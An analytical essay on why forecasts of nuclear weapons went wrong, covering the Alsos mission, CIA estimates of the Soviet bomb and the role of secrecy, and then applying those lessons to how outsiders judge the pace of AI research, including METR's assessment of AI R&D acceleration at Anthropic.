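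Flerov had inferred an American project because papers stopped appearing. If missing papers are evidence of a secret project, continued publication must be evidence against one, though perhaps only weak evidence. The Americans counted both secrecy and openness as signs of a German bomb, so almost nothing they could observe from a distance would have reassured them.

They were right that silence proved little, since German intelligence had missed even the American factories. In 1942 Bush tried to find German plants by looking for unusual demand for electricity and cooling water, but he gave up after learning that Germany had enough spare power to run one without visible new power stations. His failure to find a plant was therefore only slight evidence that none existed.

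Some people in Britain had a better method: they looked for things that a large project would have disrupted. A physicist who had been in Britain during the war told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that he had checked the lists of German university lectures that a physics journal printed every semester, and found nearly all the German physicists teaching in their usual places. He thought the lists were hard to fake, since local people would notice if a professor was missing. Another AIP interviewee, who had worked in British intelligence, said that he and his colleagues could infer "fairly reliably" that Germany had no big project that was far along. Both men were speaking long afterwards, when they knew the answer. But Houghton also reports that the British had found nothing to connect Germany's scientists and raw materials with the industrial effort a bomb would need.

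The Allies could have shared such evidence more freely. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that by the summer of 1942 the British knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, one of them a physics institute, and that they didn't tell the Americans. If true, this suggested laboratory research, though it would not have ruled out a plant for separating uranium-235, which needs no heavy water. In Houghton's account, Groves, who took over American atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943, got what he could from the British and shared only as much as he had to in return.

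### What the Alsos mission found

Groves concluded that he would have to send people to look. The Alsos mission, a small group of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany. Officially it studied all German military science, to hide its interest in uranium from the Germans. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves was horrified to learn that "alsos" was the Greek word for "groves". He kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

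The mission's chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had known Heisenberg since 1925. Clues found in France and the Netherlands led him to the university at Strasbourg, where, according to HistoryNet, the Germans had installed several leading scientists and ordered equipment for nuclear research. The Allies took the city in November 1944. The mission's men caught some of the physicists disguised as medics but learned nothing from questioning them, Big Think reports. Goudsmit concluded from the physicists' papers that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as the museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes him.

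He was right. Speer had settled for a small reactor project nearly two and a half years earlier. The papers were convincing partly because they were not meant for the Allies to read, which made them hard to dismiss as a trick. The mission confirmed his conclusion in 1945, when it captured the German laboratories and most of the leading scientists. Wellerstein, whom the museum also quotes, says the Allies' knowledge of the German programme changed gradually, so Strasbourg probably settled doubts that some people already had.

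### When would the Soviets have one?

After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a fission bomb was possible, so Americans forecasting the Soviet bomb between 1945 and 1949 only had to estimate when it would arrive. Their forecasts are evidence of how secrecy affects estimates of timing, but they can't show how well people judge whether something can be built at all.

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected these forecasts. The Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949.

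| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | Three years for the science and five for the industry with a major effort; seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1950 or 1953 with a major effort; otherwise 1952–55 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort | 1950–65 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy, probably 20 | 1960–65 |
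| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None |
| Compton | 1948 | At least four years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |
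| Laurence | November 1948 | About four years | 1952 |

In 1954, at the hearings on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said of his forecast, "This was a bad guess."

Gordin concludes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect the bomb later, and that the earlier dates given by people with less access were more accurate. His best example is Groves, who alone had information about every part of the Manhattan Project. Groves was also one of the few forecasters who knew that an Anglo-American trust had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium. As an engineer, he thought the factories were the hard part, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met leading Soviet colleagues before the war and considered them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos.

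The second conclusion is less informative than it sounds. The bomb came sooner than almost everyone expected, so people who named shorter times were bound to do better, whatever their reasons. Gordin himself says the physicists weren't really closer to being right. The obstacles Groves named, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, slowed the Soviets most. Groves had not allowed for Stalin, who could starve the civilian economy and strip factories from the countries his army occupied to build a bomb. The physicists hadn't allowed for him either, but their estimates depended less on the parts of the work he could speed up.

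The link between access and later dates is also weak. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz probably knew less than Groves about uranium supplies, but they were not outsiders. All three had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Bethe had led the theorists at Los Alamos. The forecasts also come from different years. Among those from 1948, the journalist Laurence and the insider Compton both named 1952, though Compton gave it as the earliest date. Gordin places the CIA outside the project's inner circle, but *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) records that many of the agency's atomic analysts came from the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section.

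The finding therefore rests mainly on Groves, whose forecasts came with conditions. Gordin treats his September 1945 forecast as an estimate of ten years, but that was the upper figure for a peacetime pace, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme. For a major effort, Groves gave three years for the science and five for the industry. That meant 1950 if the two could overlap, which would be closer than Szilard or Bethe and Seitz came, or 1953 if the industry had to wait for the science. His November 1945 forecast was poor on any reading, although it was also conditional on the Soviets working in complete secrecy. Much of his error seems to have been about how hard the Soviets would try, which he could not have learned from any secret about the American bomb.

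Some forecasters also didn't make clear what they were predicting. To "have the bomb" could mean that a country's scientists understood the principles, or that it had a working reactor, had tested a weapon or had a stockpile. Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years. His forecast was about 20 months too early if he meant a test, but it may have been too late if he meant scientific understanding, because Soviet physicists had begun working out the physics during the war.

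### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The CIA's mistake is easier to trace than Groves's, because its analysts wrote down their reasoning. They started from the American project and adjusted for what they knew of Soviet resources, especially uranium. Steury reports that in June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a very small reactor, like Fermi's in December 1942. If the Soviets then moved as fast as the Americans had, they could have a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

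The Soviet test came five months before that limit. Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide because it left out the help the Soviets got from spies, German scientists and published American reports, and from knowing that a bomb would work. But the American timetable was much more accurate before the analysts adjusted it. They treated it as the worst case and added more than three years, mostly because they thought the Soviets lacked uranium.

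They had evidence to the contrary. In the winter of 1946–47 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to make uranium metal, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The CIA's analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. At that rate, in less than four years the Soviets would have used up all the uranium the analysts thought they had.

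The Soviets were making far more calcium than they needed to process the uranium that Western analysts believed they had. Either their reserves were larger than estimated, or they were making calcium they couldn't use. The analysts trusted their estimate of the reserves and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. But the estimate came from prewar geological surveys, made when hardly anyone had a reason to look for uranium. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

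American scientists had taken a lack of news about a German bomb to mean that the Germans were hiding one, but the CIA took a lack of known Soviet uranium to mean that there wasn't much. American views of the two countries probably contributed to this difference. According to Houghton, many American scientists and officials had revered German science but regarded Soviet science as backward. The CIA's analysts were more careful about graphite. In a declassified estimate at the National Security Archive, they wrote that there were "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making graphite for reactors, but that they could not dismiss a graphite reactor.

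Gordin also blames the division of American intelligence into agencies that could not pool what they knew. The air force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured early dates for the Soviet bomb, and the navy favoured late ones. Houghton similarly credits the wartime success against Germany partly to Groves's central control, which the government dismantled after the war. Dividing the work can't have helped, but the CIA had the Bitterfeld reports in its own files and still discounted them. The air force, the army, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission all agreed to the CIA's estimate of July 1948. Goudsmit also had an advantage that no reorganisation could have given the CIA, because the army had taken him to Strasbourg and the CIA had no such access to the Urals.

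### Five years from when?

Gordin points out that "five years" was a popular forecast for the Soviet bomb throughout the period. People who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, but counting from those later years. They could repeat the number in good conscience because few of them specified what the Soviets would have after five years. It seemed well supported because so many people agreed on it, even though their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

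A forecaster can reasonably repeat the same estimate every year if the Soviets are getting no closer to a bomb. Suppose the forecaster thinks each year brings a one-in-five chance of a Soviet bomb. The average wait is then five years, and it is still five years after a year with no bomb and no other news. A country that is building reactors and mines gets closer every year, so a forecaster who keeps saying five years needs evidence that the work has stalled.

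The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) reported to President Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" the previous summer. It also reported that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The analysts therefore raised their forecast of the Soviet stockpile to a maximum of 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, but they kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. If a shortage of uranium was the main reason for expecting a late bomb, the higher uranium estimate should have led them to forecast an earlier date.

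Gordin uses the CIA's dates as an example of a forecast that drifts while staying five years away, since 1950 was five years after Hiroshima and 1953 was five years after the 1948 estimate. The earlier estimates that Steury quotes don't fit this very well. In October 1946, American analysts forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they thought a bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly impossible before 1951. By July 1948, they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated both on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. They kept to a fixed date, which at least let other people check it. Steury concludes that their forecasts became "more precise but less accurate".

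Having two dates also helped the CIA defend itself. A few weeks after the test, its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told members of Congress that he didn't think the agency had been taken by surprise, because it had been wrong by only a "few months" (quoted in *JOE-1*, 2009). He was counting from mid-1950, but the date his analysts had called most probable was almost four years after the test.

The government had not relied entirely on the forecast. Lewis Strauss, the financier to whom Szilard had written about fission in 1939, was now an atomic energy commissioner, and he wanted a way to detect foreign tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. Truman was able to announce the Soviet explosion on 23 September, less than four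 weeks after it happened.

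## What caused the errors

The CIA misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb partly because the Soviet Union hid its uranium mines, but Rutherford misjudged atomic power in a 1933 speech even though nobody was hiding information from him. The twelve forecasts below run from that speech to the CIA's estimate, and surviving documents or recollections suggest why each one was wrong.

| Forecaster | Access | Claim | Outcome | Likeliest cause of error |
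|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, September 1933 | Published work | Power from atoms is "moonshine" | First reactor in December 1942 | Nobody had discovered fission |
| Fermi, early 1939 | Published work and his own experiments | Ten percent chance of a chain reaction | He produced one in December 1942 | Nobody had counted the neutrons from fission |
| Bohr, spring 1939 | Published work | A bomb would take a whole country's efforts | About 0.4 percent of American GDP at the peak | Nobody had calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed |
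| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Published work | Critical mass of about 600 grams | Too low by a factor of tens | No measurements with fast neutrons |
| Soviet physicists, 1940 | Published work and their own | A reactor needs enriched uranium | False | They considered only one layout |
| Compton's panel, May 1941 | Secret American work, few British papers | Uranium-235 is not urgent | It fuelled the Hiroshima bomb | Nobody on the panel raised fast neutrons; Briggs kept the British papers in his safe |
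| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Secret British work | A separation plant costs $20 million | At least $870 million | Nobody had built such a plant |
| Heisenberg, 1941 | Secret German work | A bomb is probably beyond Germany's enemies | American bombs in 1945 | He had not calculated the critical mass; Allied secrecy |
| American programme heads, May 1942 | Secret American work | Six bombs by July 1944 | First bomb in July 1945 | Untested factories; rivalry between methods |
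| Compton, June 1942 | Secret American work, rumours about Germany | German bombs in 1943 | Germany never built one | German secrecy; he assumed a German head start |
| Japanese navy committee, March 1943 | Little foreign work after 1940 | Not even the United States can finish during the war | It finished a month before Japan surrendered | Underestimating American industry; American secrecy |
| CIA, July 1948 | American secrets, reports from Germany | Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Soviet secrecy; analysts discounted contrary evidence |

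### Would open files have helped?

Secrecy can mislead a forecaster only if someone else has better information. We can therefore imagine that each of these forecasters could have read every notebook and secret file that existed on the day of the forecast.

Complete openness would hardly have changed six of the twelve forecasts, because their errors came from missing physics and untested industry. In 1933 nobody knew of fission. When Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent, nobody had measured how many neutrons fission releases. Nobody had worked out a critical mass for uranium-235 when Bohr dismissed the bomb, or measured how that isotope responds to fast neutrons when Frisch and Peierls wrote. The MAUD Committee and the American programme heads were estimating the cost and speed of factories unlike any that existed.

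The other six forecasters would have done much better with information that other people already had. Compton could have seen that Germany had no significant bomb project. His 1941 panel would have seen the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, then fourteen months old, and Heisenberg would have seen the MAUD report. The Japanese experts could have read the American forecast of December 1942, which gave a good chance of regular production by mid-1945. The Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, but Ord records that Fermi and Szilard had both realised by July 1939 that this was a poor arrangement. The CIA would have learned that the Soviets had more uranium than its analysts believed.

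Open files would have improved six of the twelve forecasts, but this even split means little because a different choice of forecasts would not split evenly. Four of those six were about another country's bomb, while the other six forecasts were all about nature or the forecaster's own side. People predicting a rival lacked facts that the rival had, but nobody had the facts needed to predict what uranium would do.

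Even then, secrecy was rarely the whole explanation. The CIA had the reports from Bitterfeld, the Japanese committee could look up the size of the American economy, and Heisenberg could have estimated the critical mass at his desk.

### What isolation and specialisation explain

By 1941 every country with a serious programme had missed something that physicists elsewhere had worked out. Most of the dates and comparisons here are Ord's:

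- The Americans had not considered a fast-neutron bomb made of uranium-235. The British and the Soviets had.
- The Soviets thought reactors needed enriched uranium. The Americans knew of better layouts.
- The British had wrongly rejected graphite as a moderator. The Americans and the Soviets thought well of it.
- The Soviets did not have the idea of a plutonium bomb. The Americans had it in May 1940, the Germans that July and the British early in 1941.

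Few of the mistakes would have lasted a year if these physicists had still been visiting each other's laboratories, so national isolation explains much of the error about physics once the war had begun. Classification caused only part of that isolation, since the war would have cut most of these contacts anyway, and Stalin had cut the Soviet ones in 1937. Having access to research also didn't guarantee that physicists would use it, as the overlooked Soviet paper on graphite showed.

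Boundaries between disciplines explain fewer of the errors in the table, but they probably contributed to the longest delay, the four years in which physicists and chemists split uranium without realising it. These boundaries also undermined the attempt at secrecy. McMillan and his colleague Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium in June 1940 because, according to Weart, they had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem. By then, other American physicists were trying to keep that connection quiet.

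Physicists also had to forecast costs outside their field. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they did not know enough about large chemical plants to estimate the cost of separation, yet they called it "certainly not prohibitive", which proved wrong for wartime Britain. The MAUD Committee made a similar mistake even though it asked engineers.

### Pairs that separate the causes

Several causes usually operated at once, so the most useful cases are pairs in which one thing was the same on both sides.

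In early 1940 British and American physicists had the same published evidence, but the British committee started from a calculation about uranium-235 and the American one from a vague warning. This difference explains much of what followed. The two groups are harder to compare by July 1941, because the British had by then done a year of experiments. Wellerstein told Grace in an interview that the American view in about 1941 was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort. The British thought a bomb was too hard for Britain but might not be very hard for the United States.

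German and American scientists gave similar forecasts, but their governments made opposite decisions. Wealth and wartime priorities explain this far better than physics does. They also explain many errors about rivals. Heisenberg and the Japanese committee underestimated how much the United States would spend on the bomb, and Groves underestimated how much Stalin would spend.

Fermi and Bothe burned their graphite within two weeks of each other, and both lost boron in doing so. Park and colleagues found that both also used a figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons that was about a sixth too low. Physicists at Columbia had measured it in 1935. A Cambridge measurement much closer to the truth had also been published, but nobody had settled which was right.

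The difference between the two projects was the pure coke from Pennsylvania, which an electrode manufacturer had found while trying to make its products conduct better. By May 1942, graphite made from this coke had raised Fermi's *k* to 0.995, from 0.87 the previous autumn. Bothe was a careful enough experimenter, but no German company had a supply of coke this pure.

The effect of personality is harder to isolate, because no two committees differed only in their chairman. Briggs's caution and Lindemann's influence over Churchill caused delays, and Nagaoka's seniority may have swayed the Japanese committee. But none of this seems enough to fully explain any row of the table. Bush, for example, was a far more forceful administrator than Briggs, but he also had doubts after reading the MAUD draft.

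Szilard, whom Wellerstein calls "half-crank and half-visionary", is the nearest thing to a controlled case. He approached people in much the same way in 1934 and 1939, but he had better evidence the second time. British physicists lost very little by ignoring him in 1934, when he had no nuclear reaction that worked. In 1939 he had one, so it mattered that the French took him for a refugee on the fringes of Columbia.

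### How secrecy kept errors alive

Secrecy did much of its damage by preventing people from correcting mistakes that had other causes. Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. In 1944 he published a revised calculation that averaged the Columbia and Cambridge figures. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had made this calculation in 1941 and had also known about the boron, he would have put carbon's absorption at 5.0 millibarns, close to the American figure of 4.9, instead of 7.5.

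By March 1942 Hanle had found a sugar with practically no boron, which would have allowed a clean measurement of carbon. But he didn't know whether anyone was still interested in carbon, and he wrote that the work would probably be worthwhile only "if carbon is really still considered". The army's reviewers had rejected carbon in a report dated 28 February.

American secrecy also hid who had useful knowledge. Szilard spent the winter of 1940–41 arguing about boron with Herbert MacPherson of National Carbon, a graphite manufacturer, without knowing that MacPherson had a physics doctorate from Berkeley and had kept up with research on moderators. A frank conversation might not have solved the problem, because MacPherson doubted that boron could escape when graphite burned. But the secrecy hid little from MacPherson, and people at the company were already speculating about what the graphite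 was for.

Divided knowledge also makes the German forecasts harder to score. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, warns against reading too much into the disbelief at Farm Hall, because not everyone joined the conversation and the German project had suffered from a lack of shared knowledge. Hahn's astonishment is good evidence of his own expectations but weaker evidence of those of Diebner, who had run the army's research.

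Bush came to think this problem was unavoidable. In September 1945 he told Truman that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

Secrecy also sometimes gave a project away. Flerov noticed missing papers, though Ord isn't sure the Americans had any realistic way to avoid giving him that clue. Soviet readers later noticed a missing sentence in the Smyth Report. Urgent orders could reveal a project too. When a physicist from the American project offered National Carbon the highest wartime priority for its graphite, a government liaison told him that he had "just stopped the entire graphite business". Anyone following that trade would have learned that the US government urgently wanted pure carbon.

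### The case that secrecy worked

Secrecy was meant to cause some of the errors in the table. Szilard wanted German physicists to underestimate the bomb, so by his standard Heisenberg's overconfidence was a success.

Weart makes the best case for the self-censorship of 1940. In 1976 he argued that if Fermi had published his result on carbon, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed", because German, Soviet and French physicists had all turned away from carbon or never seriously considered it. Later work on Germany's coke shortage removes most of the German part of his argument. The French part weakens his case, because Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in 1940 and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Szilard's secrecy therefore helped to mislead an ally, which learned of its mistake only when the Americans pointed it out.

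Szilard also asked the *Physical Review* not to print a paper of his own, finished in February 1940, whose detailed calculations showed a strong possibility that a reactor would work. Weart thinks publishing it would have greatly stimulated reactor research in several countries. It might well have corrected the Soviet mistake about layouts three years sooner.

The other important paper was Louis Turner's on plutonium. Soviet readers overlooked the neptunium paper for three years, but Turner's title, "Atomic Energy from U238", would have been hard for a physicist interested in bombs to miss. Withholding the paper kept the idea from Germany for about two months, until Weizsäcker had a similar one in July. It kept the idea from the Soviet Union for almost three years, although Soviet nuclear research had stopped for about half of that time.

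The most valuable secret was probably that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares the decision to build one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins. A government that spends one billion dollars on a bomb that costs two billion loses the billion. As long as a government doubts that a bomb is feasible, it makes sense to spend little, as Speer and Stalin both did.

It is hard to say how much this mattered during the war. Germany and Japan lacked the resources to use a better forecast, and the Soviet Union had spies. The people who set up the physicists' voluntary self-censorship expected it to be temporary, but according to Wellerstein, it gradually turned into government secrecy and then, by 1943, into military secrecy.

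### What Rutherford and Fermi prove

Writers on future technology often cite two of the forecasts in the table. In *The Precipice*, Ord tells how Rutherford dismissed atomic energy and how Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" four years before he produced one. Ord concludes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it".

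In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same men to make a stronger argument. He doubts that anyone will predict the arrival of AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. He argues that a breakthrough depends on "peak knowledge, not average knowledge", so people outside the leading project cannot tell how close it is. Even the leaders may not know until very late. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, and experts tend to say "fifty years" in both cases.

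The nuclear record supports part of this. By late 1942 Fermi could see his reactor would work, while Heisenberg still thought Germany was ahead. But working inside the leading project did not guarantee an accurate timeline. The programme heads' forecast of May 1942 was off by a year, and Compton's panel had made a better one twelve months earlier with much less information. Some of Yudkowsky's details are also unreliable. He says Rutherford dismissed energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until five years after Rutherford's speech. He also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power might be fifty years off, but admits he has lost the source.

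Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, largely agreed with Ord's and Yudkowsky's conclusions but thought their examples were weaker than they looked. Rutherford's forecast was partly self-defeating, because his confidence provoked Szilard to try to prove him wrong. Fermi turned out to mean a ten percent chance, which a single success cannot refute. Their third example was Wilbur Wright's private remark to his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The evidence for it is Wright's own recollection in 1908, and he may have been venting his frustration.

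Aird's more serious objection was that the authors, he suspected, had gone looking for failures or already knew of these because other people had. Suppose experts have dismissed a thousand technologies in print. Ten of those dismissals were wrong if the experts were right 99 percent of the time, and 990 were wrong if they were right only 1 percent of the time. A determined search would find the essay's four examples in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Aird also quoted the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who had noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list forecasts that came true, while sceptics list ones that failed.

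One reader replied that the link between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea made expert forecasts look even less reliable, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt the discovery. If experts' denials regularly had that effect, their forecasts would be worse than useless. Aird accepted that the link strengthened the case for unpredictability, but doubted that forecasts usually have this effect.

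Another reader argued that a sound forecast that misleads everyone who hears it is hardly better than a wrong one. If scientists say "remote" when they mean ten percent, the public still can't learn from them that something is close. Aird replied that the difference matters because the remedies differ. This seems right, and Fermi's case shows how easy the remedy can be, since Rabi asked him what he meant and got a number at once. The same reader made a better point about the number itself, that Fermi in 1939 lacked most of the information he needed.

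A third objection was that people can nearly always find an excuse for a failed forecast, such as that the speaker was joking, was misquoted, or meant something narrower. A fair comparison would examine successful forecasts just as strictly. Vernadsky's correct prediction of 1922 would look weaker under that scrutiny, because it allowed anything from a few years to a century.

### Looking for a fairer sample

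The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in reply to Aird that hand-picked examples can still be useful if they come from a small enough group. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are both among the hundred most important technologies, at least 2 percent of those technologies surprised almost everyone. This estimate doesn't require counting every forecast ever made, but it depends on what counts as surprise. Hiroshima astonished the public even though newspapers had described uranium bombs six years earlier.

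His second suggestion was to use a list that AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change, had compiled for another purpose. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. It found ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons, that clearly advanced some measure of progress more than another century on the previous trend would have. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Grace lists "late understanding" among the possible reasons for the jump, meaning that people realised such weapons were possible only when it was already worth building them on a huge scale.

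This list is less selective than a set of four famous blunders, but the group chose its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. It didn't choose them based on what experts had predicted, and people can sometimes see a jump coming. Grace notes that someone watching the speed of rockets could have foreseen the sudden gain from intercontinental missiles.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, examined many of these projects and found that the experts nearly always disagreed about what would work until it had been done. The engineers of the first transatlantic telegraph disagreed about how signals travel along a very long cable. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely varying estimates of the first bomb's power, and some expected it to fail. Korzekwa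 adds that such people "mostly knew what they didn't know". That was true of the Chicago scientists who told Groves in 1942 that their estimate of the plutonium needed might be wrong by a factor of ten, but not of Bohr in 1939, who had not asked how little uranium-235 might be enough.

Korzekwa acknowledges weaknesses in his evidence. Volunteers suggested many of the technologies, the group favoured those with clear measurements, and he puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. His cases are also nearly all inventions that succeeded. Measuring how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a technology would require starting with the dismissals, including correct ones about machines that nobody managed to build.

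## What AI companies know and outsiders do not

In the spring of 1939, a physicist could read nearly all the evidence on fission in journals. Forecasters of AI in late 2026 see much less of the evidence in their field, because frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, keep a good deal of it private. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. The fullest outside look at the hidden evidence came in November 2026, when an evaluator reported on the pace of research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The evaluator published its conclusions but could not publish most of the evidence it had found most useful.

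### Private and public evidence

| Question | What outsiders can observe | What companies mostly keep private |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the best AI? | Released models and their scores on benchmarks (standard tests) | Internal models, which a company has built or uses but has not released |
| How do companies make it? | Published papers | Training methods and unpublished experiments, including failures |
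| How fast is research moving? | Release dates and statistics that companies choose to publish | How far AI speeds up a company's own research |
| How much computing power is there? | Chip sales and satellite images of data centres | How a company divides its computing between training, experiments and customers |
| What can a company afford? | Prices and financial filings | Detailed plans and forecasts for future models |

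Outsiders can learn a fair amount from the middle column. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares how well different curves fitted to past scores predict later ones. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Financial filings also help. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

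The statistics that companies volunteer are harder to use. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Nobody can convert that increase into a rate of progress without knowing what the extra code was for.

### Models in use before release

Little evidence shows how long AI companies use their models before releasing them. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023. Those seven months included safety testing, and the dates don't show how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model. This example is also old by the field's standards.

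The day most of a company's employees get a new model is a better date to track than its public launch. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that Anthropic's evaluators used this date to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Someone who watches only launches can't see that a model is already helping to build its successor before it is released.

Leaving out the internal models changes how the trend looks. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks this explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace only slightly, from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9, but a one-time jump and a lasting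 acceleration imply very different forecasts for 2027.

A constant delay also leaves outsiders further behind when progress speeds up. Suppose a company always uses a model for four months before releasing it. If the pace of progress doubles, outsiders go from four months behind to the equivalent of eight months behind at the old pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and is funded by donations. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on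 benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

This was far more than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR also neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and what employees told it.

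Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could show was a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. These scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs, as *AI Is Speeding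 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A reader with only the published scores could therefore reasonably conclude that there was almost no acceleration (a factor of 1.1) or that the pace had nearly tripled. METR based its narrower judgment partly on evidence it could not show.

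### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

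In informal emoji polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) shows how employees could be about 12 times as fast while their company moves only twice as fast.

Cotra divides progress into two sources, more computing power and better methods of using it. If each had supplied half of the old pace, and computing grew no faster than before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two equal weight, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so they would have to work four to nine times as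 fast. Because the easy discoveries come first, the necessary speed-up grows over time. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times by now, close to the employees' twelve. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, since the employees' comes from an emoji poll and Cotra's from assumed weights.

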